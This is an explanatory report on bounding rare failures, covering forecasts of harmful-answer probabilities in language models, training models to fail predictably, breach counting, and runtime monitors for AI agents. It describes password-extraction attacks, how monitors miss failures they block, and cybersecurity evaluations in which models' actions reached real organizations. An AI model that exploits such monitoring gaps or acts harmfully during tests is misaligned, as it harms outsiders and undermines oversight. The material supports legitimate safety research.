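|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these may be judging errors, which accumulate over repeated samples. But Olmo's figure is low enough that, if the judge errs equally often on every model, its error rate can be at most about 1 in 50,000.

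The method can also be checked against ordinary sampling only up to a point, because 10,000 samples cannot measure probabilities much below 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report an estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, but there is no measurement to compare it with. Importance sampling can also miss a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives, just as a traffic simulation full of hard braking can miss crashes caused by cars cutting in.

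### Rewording and unseen queries

Small changes in wording can change $p$ by orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, one rewording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimate of $p$ from about 1 in 8 million to 0.28. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to the exact wording tested, and an evaluation with one version of each question misses much of the variation in how real users phrase it.

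They then split the 7,725 rewordings at random, with 30 percent for evaluation and 70 percent as unseen queries. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the predicted chance that the worst of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. These predictions agreed well with the results on the unseen queries.

The test was fairly easy because, with 25 rewordings of each request, nearly every request in the unseen group also had a version in the evaluation. The calculation uses the observed distribution without extending its tail, so it assigns zero probability to a query worse than the worst one evaluated. The two methods complement each other well, though, because importance sampling can supply realistic values of $p$ and the straight-line fit can extrapolate from them.

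Importance sampling requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models seldom have. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, using models that do not reason at length before answering. For an agent that works through many steps with a user, testers would also need a model of how the user responds to each step.

### Where forecast errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum analyzed why the straight line misses. When evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, the error in the score of the worst query is approximately

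$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} \approx T + C - G$$

where

- $T$ is noise from the random positions of the highest scores;
- $C$ is the effect of curvature in the tail;
- $G$ is the effect of a dangerous kind of query that is missing from the evaluation.

The noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. It also tends to make forecasts too high, which may be why only 34 percent of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. With 44 evaluation queries, 891 deployment queries and a perfectly straight tail, the average forecast would be correct for a deployment 2.7 times as large. Placing the ten points differently can remove this bias but not the scatter. At these sizes, the typical error is as large as the error from misjudging the number of deployment queries by a factor of 25.

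Curvature makes the forecast too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter.

If the evaluation leaves out a kind of query, the forecast is always too low, just as a return level is too low when the braking record happens to contain no crashes. The ten highest scores reflect only the kinds of query in the evaluation, even if the line fits them well.

If deployment queries come from a different distribution than the evaluation queries, the forecast has a further error, which can be of any size. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of overall similarity and still have very different worst queries. In their proof, about two unusual queries in each deployment are enough to cause this. A developer therefore can't justify a forecast by showing that test traffic and real traffic look alike on average.

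### Underprediction on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on 85,601 English prompts from a dataset of messages people had sent to a chatbot, all marked as toxic in the dataset. The unwanted behavior was starting the reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models, six from Qwen3 and five from Gemma 3, with 44 evaluation prompts and 200 random draws for each deployment size.

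The forecast was too low for all eleven models at one or more deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the actual probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast in the median draw. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. In the Gemma family, the actual probability was 55 times the forecast for the smallest model, 5 times for the next and 246 times for the largest.

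These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because they take each model's worst deployment size and use a very small evaluation. In a related test on Qwen3 0.6B, the average forecast for a deployment ten times as large was too low with 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000, so the method can err in either direction. One likely reason it did worse here than for Jones and colleagues is that a single instruction to one model had produced all of their queries about a given substance. Real prompts come from many people with different purposes, so they are more likely to include rare kinds of query.

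### Training models to fail predictably

No forecaster can predict a kind of failure from queries that contain no trace of it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its worst failures fall on the line extrapolated from its ordinary scores.

During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the evaluation set, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it. An extra penalty discourages other changes to the model's behavior.

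A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In an early run without protection against this, the forecasting error fell, but the highest probability of the unwanted behavior rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum now block any adjustment that works by raising a query's risk score. For developers who want to change the model as little as possible, they offer a version that lets a score rise again only if training had pushed it below its original value.

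The main version was tested on Qwen3 0.6B, which had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32 percent of the prompts were optimized attacks, so an evaluation of 44 prompts usually had none, while a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the average squared error of the forecasts fell by a factor of about 60. The typical forecast had been off by a factor of 57 in probability, and this fell to a factor of 1.8. Training the model directly to keep the secret made leaks about as unlikely as the main version did, but reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

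Results elsewhere were less striking. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the new training improved the forecast by a factor of 14, no better than training the agent to perform well. The new training had an advantage only after a statistical correction to both forecasts, with a factor of 52 compared with 26 for performance training. The first attempts on real toxic prompts produced impressive forecasts but ruined the models. The replies that Schwarzer and Niekum checked were unusable and mostly asterisks. The cautious version kept ordinary replies intact, reduced the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, and gave better forecasts for 33 of 40 test sets.

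Training on a risk score can also teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer. The score in the password test covered only the first word of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. To test for this, Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model on a harder version of the test. The model leaked the password in 388 replies before this training and in none after it.

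This evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters and mostly from artificial tasks. The training also needs risk scores for as many queries as the deployment it simulates, so it is useful mainly to developers who will make many later forecasts from small evaluations. It has not been tested on any kind of attack that was absent from training, the case that matters most for a bound.

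### Using a forecast to bound user behavior

To use a forecast, designers have to count only the queries of the kind that the evaluation covered. Suppose the evaluation covered requests for a kind of dangerous information, and a service answers a billion queries a day, of which one in 100,000 is such a request. The exposure is then 10,000 queries a day, or 3.65 million a year. The line from the earlier example gives the worst query an elicitation probability of 0.13 in a typical day and 0.63 in a year.

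If the designers choose one year as the return period, the bound is a query that draws a harmful answer 63 percent of the time, so the monitor has to be able to catch that answer without help from the model's refusals. The same line implies about 1.5 harmful answers a day from all the relevant queries together. If the monitor caught nine in ten of those, whatever the query, about one a week would get through. Before release, designers could compare that rate with the tolerable one.

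The forecast applies to people who send queries like those in the evaluation and try each one once. Designers still need the limits on attempts and access from the previous section to guard against people who repeat a query or adapt it based on the answers.

A high forecast is also more useful than a low one. A forecast of frequent failures at the planned scale gives the developer good reason to strengthen the model or the monitor before release, and a false alarm wastes only time and money. A low forecast may be correct, or the evaluation may have missed a kind of query that causes failures. Designers should therefore use a low forecast to set a bound only for the kinds of query they have sampled, and look for the missing kinds by other means, such as asking skilled testers to break the model.

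## Turning an estimate into a bound and checking it in operation

Designers should state the exposure and the target, estimate the tail, and take an upper confidence limit, rather than copy a return level from a fitted curve straight into the monitor. They should then compare that limit with physical limits and allow for mistakes in the method. Finally, they should test what the fallback does when the bound fails and write down which events would make them revise the bound. The example of the hard-braking car ahead uses entirely invented traffic figures to show how much each step changes the result.

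### From a target to an upper limit

Each car in a fleet of 1,000 drives ten hours a day and has 50 encounters with a car ahead in that time. The designers allow one breach every two million hours, the figure derived earlier from a target of one fatal accident per billion hours. At five encounters an hour, that is one breach in 10 million encounters, or one every 200 days for the fleet.

The designers have records of 100,000 encounters, and the car ahead braked harder than 6 m/s² in 100 of them. The fitted curve is the earlier one with a shape of −0.2, which gives a return level of 9.4 m/s². The true level could easily be higher, so they calculate a one-sided 95 percent upper limit, which would fall below the true level in only 5 percent of such records. Using the profile likelihood, they raise the candidate level until the best-fitting curve with that level has a log-likelihood 1.35 below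 the maximum. The earlier cutoff of 1.92 is for two-sided intervals. For a typical record of this size, the limit is about 11.6 m/s².

Tire grip makes the heaviest of these tails implausible. If the designers refit the curve with its maximum again fixed at 12 m/s², they have only one parameter left to estimate. The return level rises to 10.1 m/s², but its upper limit drops to 10.5. The table gives the gap the RSS formula then requires at 30 m/s, with the other values as in the first example.

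| Basis for the bound | Front-car braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate from the record | 9.4 m/s² | 87 m |
| Upper limit from the record alone | 11.6 m/s² | 97 m |
| Upper limit with a maximum of 12 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 93 m |
| Chosen bound | 11 m/s² | 95 m |
| Assumed physical maximum | 12 m/s² | 98 m |

The designers choose 11 m/s² because the assumed maximum may be wrong and because the calculation may contain a mistake. If the true maximum were 14 m/s², the upper limit would be about 11.0.

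### Allowing for a flawed calculation

A confidence limit covers chance variation in the data, but not a wrong formula or a false assumption. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. Then

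$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose the calculated risk is $10^{-9}$, the chance of a flaw is $10^{-3}$, and the risk if there is a flaw is $10^{-2}$. The total is about $10^{-5}$, ten thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so refining the calculation until it gives $10^{-12}$ would barely change the total.

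A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite hospital studies in which 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations had the wrong dose, even though a mistake could kill. Neither figure measures engineering errors, and the risk given a flaw is even harder to estimate. But even rough values show that a calculated risk of one in a billion should not be accepted as the true risk.

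If a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, a mistake in it has probably made the figure too low, because almost any other figure is higher. For moderate risks, a mistake could just as well have made the figure too high. Ord and colleagues reply to the objection that no argument can then ever be good enough by pointing out that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If each argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, both are flawed only one time in a million.

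Independent arguments are hard to produce, however. Two teams who fit different curves to the same braking record will both miss any kind of event that it doesn't contain. Ord and colleagues suggest examining the theory, the model and the calculation separately, which helps show what two arguments share. A second programmer can catch an arithmetic slip, such as the wrong sign in Jones and colleagues' published formula, but checking whether the record represents future traffic requires new data.

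*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below $10^{-40}$. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support a probability that small.

For the braking bound, suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the estimate is flawed, and that if it is, cars ahead would exceed any bound in this range once in 100,000 encounters. The possible flaw alone then adds one breach in 10 million encounters, which equals the whole target. With a bound of 10.5 m/s², the total breach rate is about twice the target. At 11 m/s², the rate calculated from the estimate falls to about one in 190 million, even on the upper-limit curve, so the total is close to the target. Widening the bound to 12 m/s² would barely lower the total, because nearly all of the remaining risk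 comes from the possible flaw. The designers would then do better to spend money on checking the estimate.

### When the tests were not isolated

Some safety arguments depend on a factual premise that nobody has checked. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026 relied on the test machines having no internet connection, and the instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that, after a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, some machines were connected. As a result, the tests affected real organizations. Neither company knew about the connection until a review in July. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the incidents would not have occurred if the machines had been isolated as intended,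 though it also found fault with the models' behavior.

If the machines really had been isolated, the risk to outsiders over the network would have been zero, so all of that risk was in the second half of Ord and colleagues' formula. No amount of data from properly isolated tests could have revealed it, but a simple check could have, such as trying to reach an outside address before each test.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the machine turns out to be connected, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and can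 mislead the model about the environment it is in.

Designers of other envelopes can list their premises in the same way, with a test for each. For the car, the premises might include that the speed sensor is accurate and that the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² of deceleration.

### Testing the fallback beyond the bound

The braking curve does not cover cases where the car ahead hits something. In the earlier example, this happened once in a million encounters, ten times the breach rate the designers allow. The designers cannot extend the bound to these collisions without a gap of 135 m, so they need to know what the fallback would do in one.

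Suppose the car ahead stops instantly when the gap is 95 m. If the automated car brakes at the planned 4 m/s², it hits the stopped car at 65 km/h. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 75 m. On a wet road where it can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 111 m to stop and hits the stopped car at 46 km/h. The fallback should therefore brake as hard as it can when the planned braking is not enough, and the car should keep a gap of at least 111 m on wet roads.

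The designers' target allows one death from breaches per 10 billion encounters. If cars ahead crash once in a million encounters, at most one in 10,000 of those crashes can be fatal if the target is to be met, even if no other breach kills anyone. To check this, engineers should simulate front cars that stop more and more abruptly, on dry, wet and icy roads, and look for any point where the harm rises suddenly.

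### Counting breaches in operation

Once the fleet is running, the designers can compare the number of breaches with the number they allowed. If breaches are independent and $\lambda$ is the expected number, the chance of seeing $k$ or more is

$$P(N \ge k) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\lambda^j}{j!}.$$

In 100 days the fleet has 5 million encounters, so at the target rate the designers expect 0.5 breaches.

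| Breaches in 100 days | Chance of at least this many at the target rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 9.0% |
| 3 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.2% |

A single breach is therefore a reason to investigate, but not to reject the bound. Three breaches are strong evidence that the rate is too high, unless they shared a cause, such as a lorry shedding its load in front of three of the fleet's cars.

The test often misses a bad bound. If the true breach rate were five times the target, the fleet would still have a 54 percent chance of recording fewer than three breaches in 100 days. The designers can learn faster by also counting milder events. The curve with a maximum of 12 m/s² implies that cars ahead brake harder than 8 m/s² about 190 times in 100 days. A rise from 190 in one period to 260 in the next would be 3.3 standard deviations if the events were independent. That would show a change in ordinary hard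 braking but would not reveal an increase in crashes.

### Checking more than once

A company that runs a new test every three months, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm in five years. Checking the same growing record every day and stopping when the result seems alarming is also misleading, because each check is another chance for a false alarm.

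One remedy is to spread a fixed error allowance over all future checks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, allows the $n$th check a false-alarm chance of $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, so the total never exceeds $\delta$ however many checks are run. With $\delta$ at 5 percent, the first check gets 3.0 percent, the second 0.8 percent and the tenth 0.03 percent. Three breaches when 0.5 were expected would raise the alarm at the first check but not at the second.

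The same paper uses this schedule to build an interval that stays valid after every observation, but the interval is far too wide for rare breaches. After 10 million encounters, it would still extend 0.0013 on either side of the measured rate, which is 13,000 times the target.

A running score works better here. Let $k$ be the number of breaches so far and $\lambda$ the number expected at the target rate. To look for a rate ten times too high, the designers calculate

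$$E = 10^{k}\,e^{-9\lambda}.$$

The score starts at 1, falls slowly during quiet periods and jumps tenfold with each breach. If the true rate is at or below the target, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, so the designers can check it every minute. Statisticians call such a score an e-process. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends e-processes for monitoring AI systems because they remain valid no matter when someone decides to stop monitoring. The drawback is slower alarms. Three breaches when 0.5 were expected give a score of only 11, though a fourth by day 138 would take it past 20.

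*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a similar method to bound a different quantity, the chance that the next session shows a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The upper limit stays valid as testing continues, so testers can stop as soon as it is low enough. The simplest version assumes that testers draw inputs independently from one fixed distribution. That assumption may be reasonable for ordinary users in a stable period, but attackers' inputs will not follow that distribution.

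### Breaches that never reach the log

Breach counts are useful only if somebody notices the breaches. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. In August, the company discovered that the review had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had a model review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other incidents as severe.

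If a log captures a share $d$ of all breaches, $n$ encounters with no recorded breach give an upper limit on the breach rate of $3/(dn)$ instead of $3/n$. A log that misses half the breaches doubles the limit. The designers can estimate $d$ by planting simulated breaches in the records and measuring the share that reviewers find. This estimate is probably too high, because people plant the kinds of breach they already know about.

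Some breaches also take time to discover. A company may not learn of a data leak for months, so a clean record from last week is weak evidence that no leak occurred. The designers should count an encounter or query as clean only after enough time has passed for someone to have found a problem.

When a monitor blocks a command, it also prevents anyone from learning whether the command would have done harm. If the monitor stops nine out of ten developing failures and the log shows no failures in $n$ attempts, the failure rate without the monitor could still be as high as $30/n$. This matters when a developer wants to relax the monitor because it "never catches anything serious". The developer should count each block as an event and replay a random sample of blocked actions in an isolated copy of the system.

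The automated car has less of this problem because its designers defined a breach by what the car ahead does, and that car's braking is visible whether or not the automated car stops in time.

### What should trigger a revision

The designers of the braking bound might agree to revise it if any of these happens:

- the running score reaches 20, or the fleet records three unrelated breaches in its first 100 days;
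- braking above 8 m/s² becomes much more common than in the previous period;
- a breach occurs in a way that is not on their list;
- someone shows that ordinary cars can brake harder than 14 m/s²;
- the fleet moves to a new city or climate, or its software changes how it follows other cars.

Each trigger needs a named person, a deadline and an interim measure. For the car, the interim measure could be the 98 m gap, which the fleet can adopt overnight. TEPCO's engineers had an estimate that should have triggered an interim measure at Fukushima, but no rule required one. The agreement should also state what evidence would justify a narrower bound, because otherwise a company under commercial pressure will find a justification for one.

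### Learned predictions for software agents

For software agents, designers often cannot write down a formula like the one for following distance. Several recent methods instead estimate the risk of each situation while the agent is running. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns from recorded runs. People first choose a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The monitor counts how often the agent moves from one state to another. If 31 of 184 moves from a state led to the stove being on, it estimates that probability as 17 percent. These estimates form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The monitor uses the chain to calculate the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and it intervenes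 if that chance drops below a threshold.

If the method has enough data, its estimate of the chance of staying safe is guaranteed, with a stated confidence, to be within a stated margin of the true chance. For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, Wang and colleagues calculate that driving needs 185 to 1,016 recorded runs and household tasks need 530 to 100,000. They used 30 runs per scenario or task, so the guarantee does not apply to their experiments. A margin of 10 points would also be far too coarse for a target like one breach in 10 million, and each halving of the margin takes roughly four times as many runs.

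In seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, ProbGuard always warned beforehand. How useful the warnings were depended on the threshold.

| Intervene when the chance of staying safe is below | Shortest and longest average warning | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.8 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.0 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 to 38.7 seconds | 100% |

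The setting that gave the longest warnings also flagged every safe drive, so those warnings are nearly useless. At the setting without false alarms, one warning came a hundredth of a second before the violation, too late for any fallback.

As with refusals, the choice of fallback mattered as much as the prediction in the household experiment, which used a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o mini, an older language model. Without the monitor, the robot completed 59 percent of tasks, and 41 percent ended unsafely. Stopping the robot whenever ProbGuard put the chance of staying safe below 90 percent reduced unsafe outcomes to 2.6 percent, but it also reduced completed tasks to 10 percent. Adding a warning to the robot's instructions instead gave 14 percent unsafe outcomes and 48 percent completed tasks.

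### The problem of dependent data

A recorded run contains thousands of observations, but they are far from independent. In ProbGuard's driving data, the car stayed in the same state from one reading to the next more than 99.9 percent of the time. If a car has a 0.1 percent chance of switching between two states at each reading, and the system takes ten readings a second, an hour gives 36,000 readings. For estimating how much time the car spends in each state, they are about as informative as 36 independent readings.

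Such persistence also made ProbGuard's strongest guarantee impractical for driving, so Wang and colleagues used a weaker one, which treats any move never seen in the data as impossible. But an event absent from 30 independent runs could still happen in almost one run in ten, by the exact form of the rule of three. The guarantee also does not cover a badly chosen set of states. If the robot's risk depends on how long the stove has been on and the states don't include that, more runs will not correct the estimate.

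Each step a language model agent takes also depends on everything it has read and written so far. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) concludes that standard sample-size guarantees do not apply directly to records of such steps. Methods like e-processes tolerate some dependence but give wider intervals, and nobody has yet adapted them fully to agents with several layers of monitoring. A simple precaution is to treat each complete run as one observation and to group runs that share a user, a prompt or a test environment. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations built by one partner, so it would be wrong to count them as four independent draws from all of Anthropic's tests.

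### Layered contracts

Bensalem and colleagues propose dividing an agent's envelope into three layers. The first checks the plan against the user's wishes and the rules before the agent acts. The second checks whether the system was approved for its current surroundings. The third checks speed, force and distance during the action. Each layer has a contract that states the layer's assumptions and how likely the layer is to deliver its guarantee if they hold.

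If the layers hold with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, then

$$P(\text{all three hold}) \ge p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2.$$

If each of the three layers works 99.9 percent of the time, the whole system is safe at least 99.7 percent of the time, even if the failures are related. The three failure rates add up because each layer guards against something different. A perfect check on the robot's speed does not help if the plan was to enter the wrong room. To meet a target of one failure in 10 million, every layer has to fail less often than that.

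The inequality is simple, but its inputs are hard to obtain. The uncertainties of the three estimates also add up. A developer who replaces the language model has to measure all the probabilities again. Bensalem and colleagues present their scheme in a position paper with illustrative numbers, and have not tested it on a working agent.

### Bayesian harm bounds

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that starts with a list of theories about how the world works and updates the probability of each as data arrive. Before an action, the monitor calculates the probability of harm under every theory that is still plausible, and blocks the action if any of these probabilities is too high.

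The monitor ranks theories by probability and treats a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Suppose the true theory started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the designers accept a 5 percent chance that the guarantee fails. Then $\alpha$ has to be below 0.05/1,000, or 1 in 20,000. With at least 95 percent probability, the true risk will never exceed the most pessimistic estimate among the plausible theories, however often the monitor checks. This result does not require independent data, which is its main advantage over the guarantee for ProbGuard.

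The drawback is extreme caution. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated game with ten possible actions, 25 rounds and an explosion if the reward was too high. With a very small $\alpha$, the monitor blocked almost everything. With a large one, it let through many dangerous actions. With values in between, it did about as well as a simpler monitor that averaged the theories' predictions. Even a monitor given the true theory allowed many explosions when it was set to allow a 10 percent risk per action, since 25 actions at that risk have a 93 percent chance of causing at least one explosion. The limit on risk per action therefore has to account for the number of actions.

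The guarantee also requires the true theory to be on the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the method, argues that nobody can verify this for an agent in an open-ended environment without first solving much of the safety problem. If every theory on the list had assumed that Anthropic's test machines were offline, the estimated risk to outsiders would have been zero under all of them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the requirement and list relaxing it as future work.

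| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | The chosen states capture everything relevant, and there are enough recorded runs | The estimated chance of staying safe is close to the true one, with stated confidence |
| Layered contracts | Each layer's success rate is known and still applies | A minimum probability that all layers hold |
| Bayesian harm bound | The true theory is on the list with a known minimum starting probability | The true risk stays below the cautious estimate at all times, with stated probability |

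Some methods offer a "bound" without this kind of guarantee. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) allow an agent to act only if its estimated ability exceeds a "bound on unobserved risk", which adds up signs of changed behavior, bias and suspicious sequences of actions. They describe the rule as a design principle, not a theorem, and leave measuring its performance to later work. A developer could use the rule to decide when to look more closely at an agent, but not to show that breaches happen less often than a target rate.
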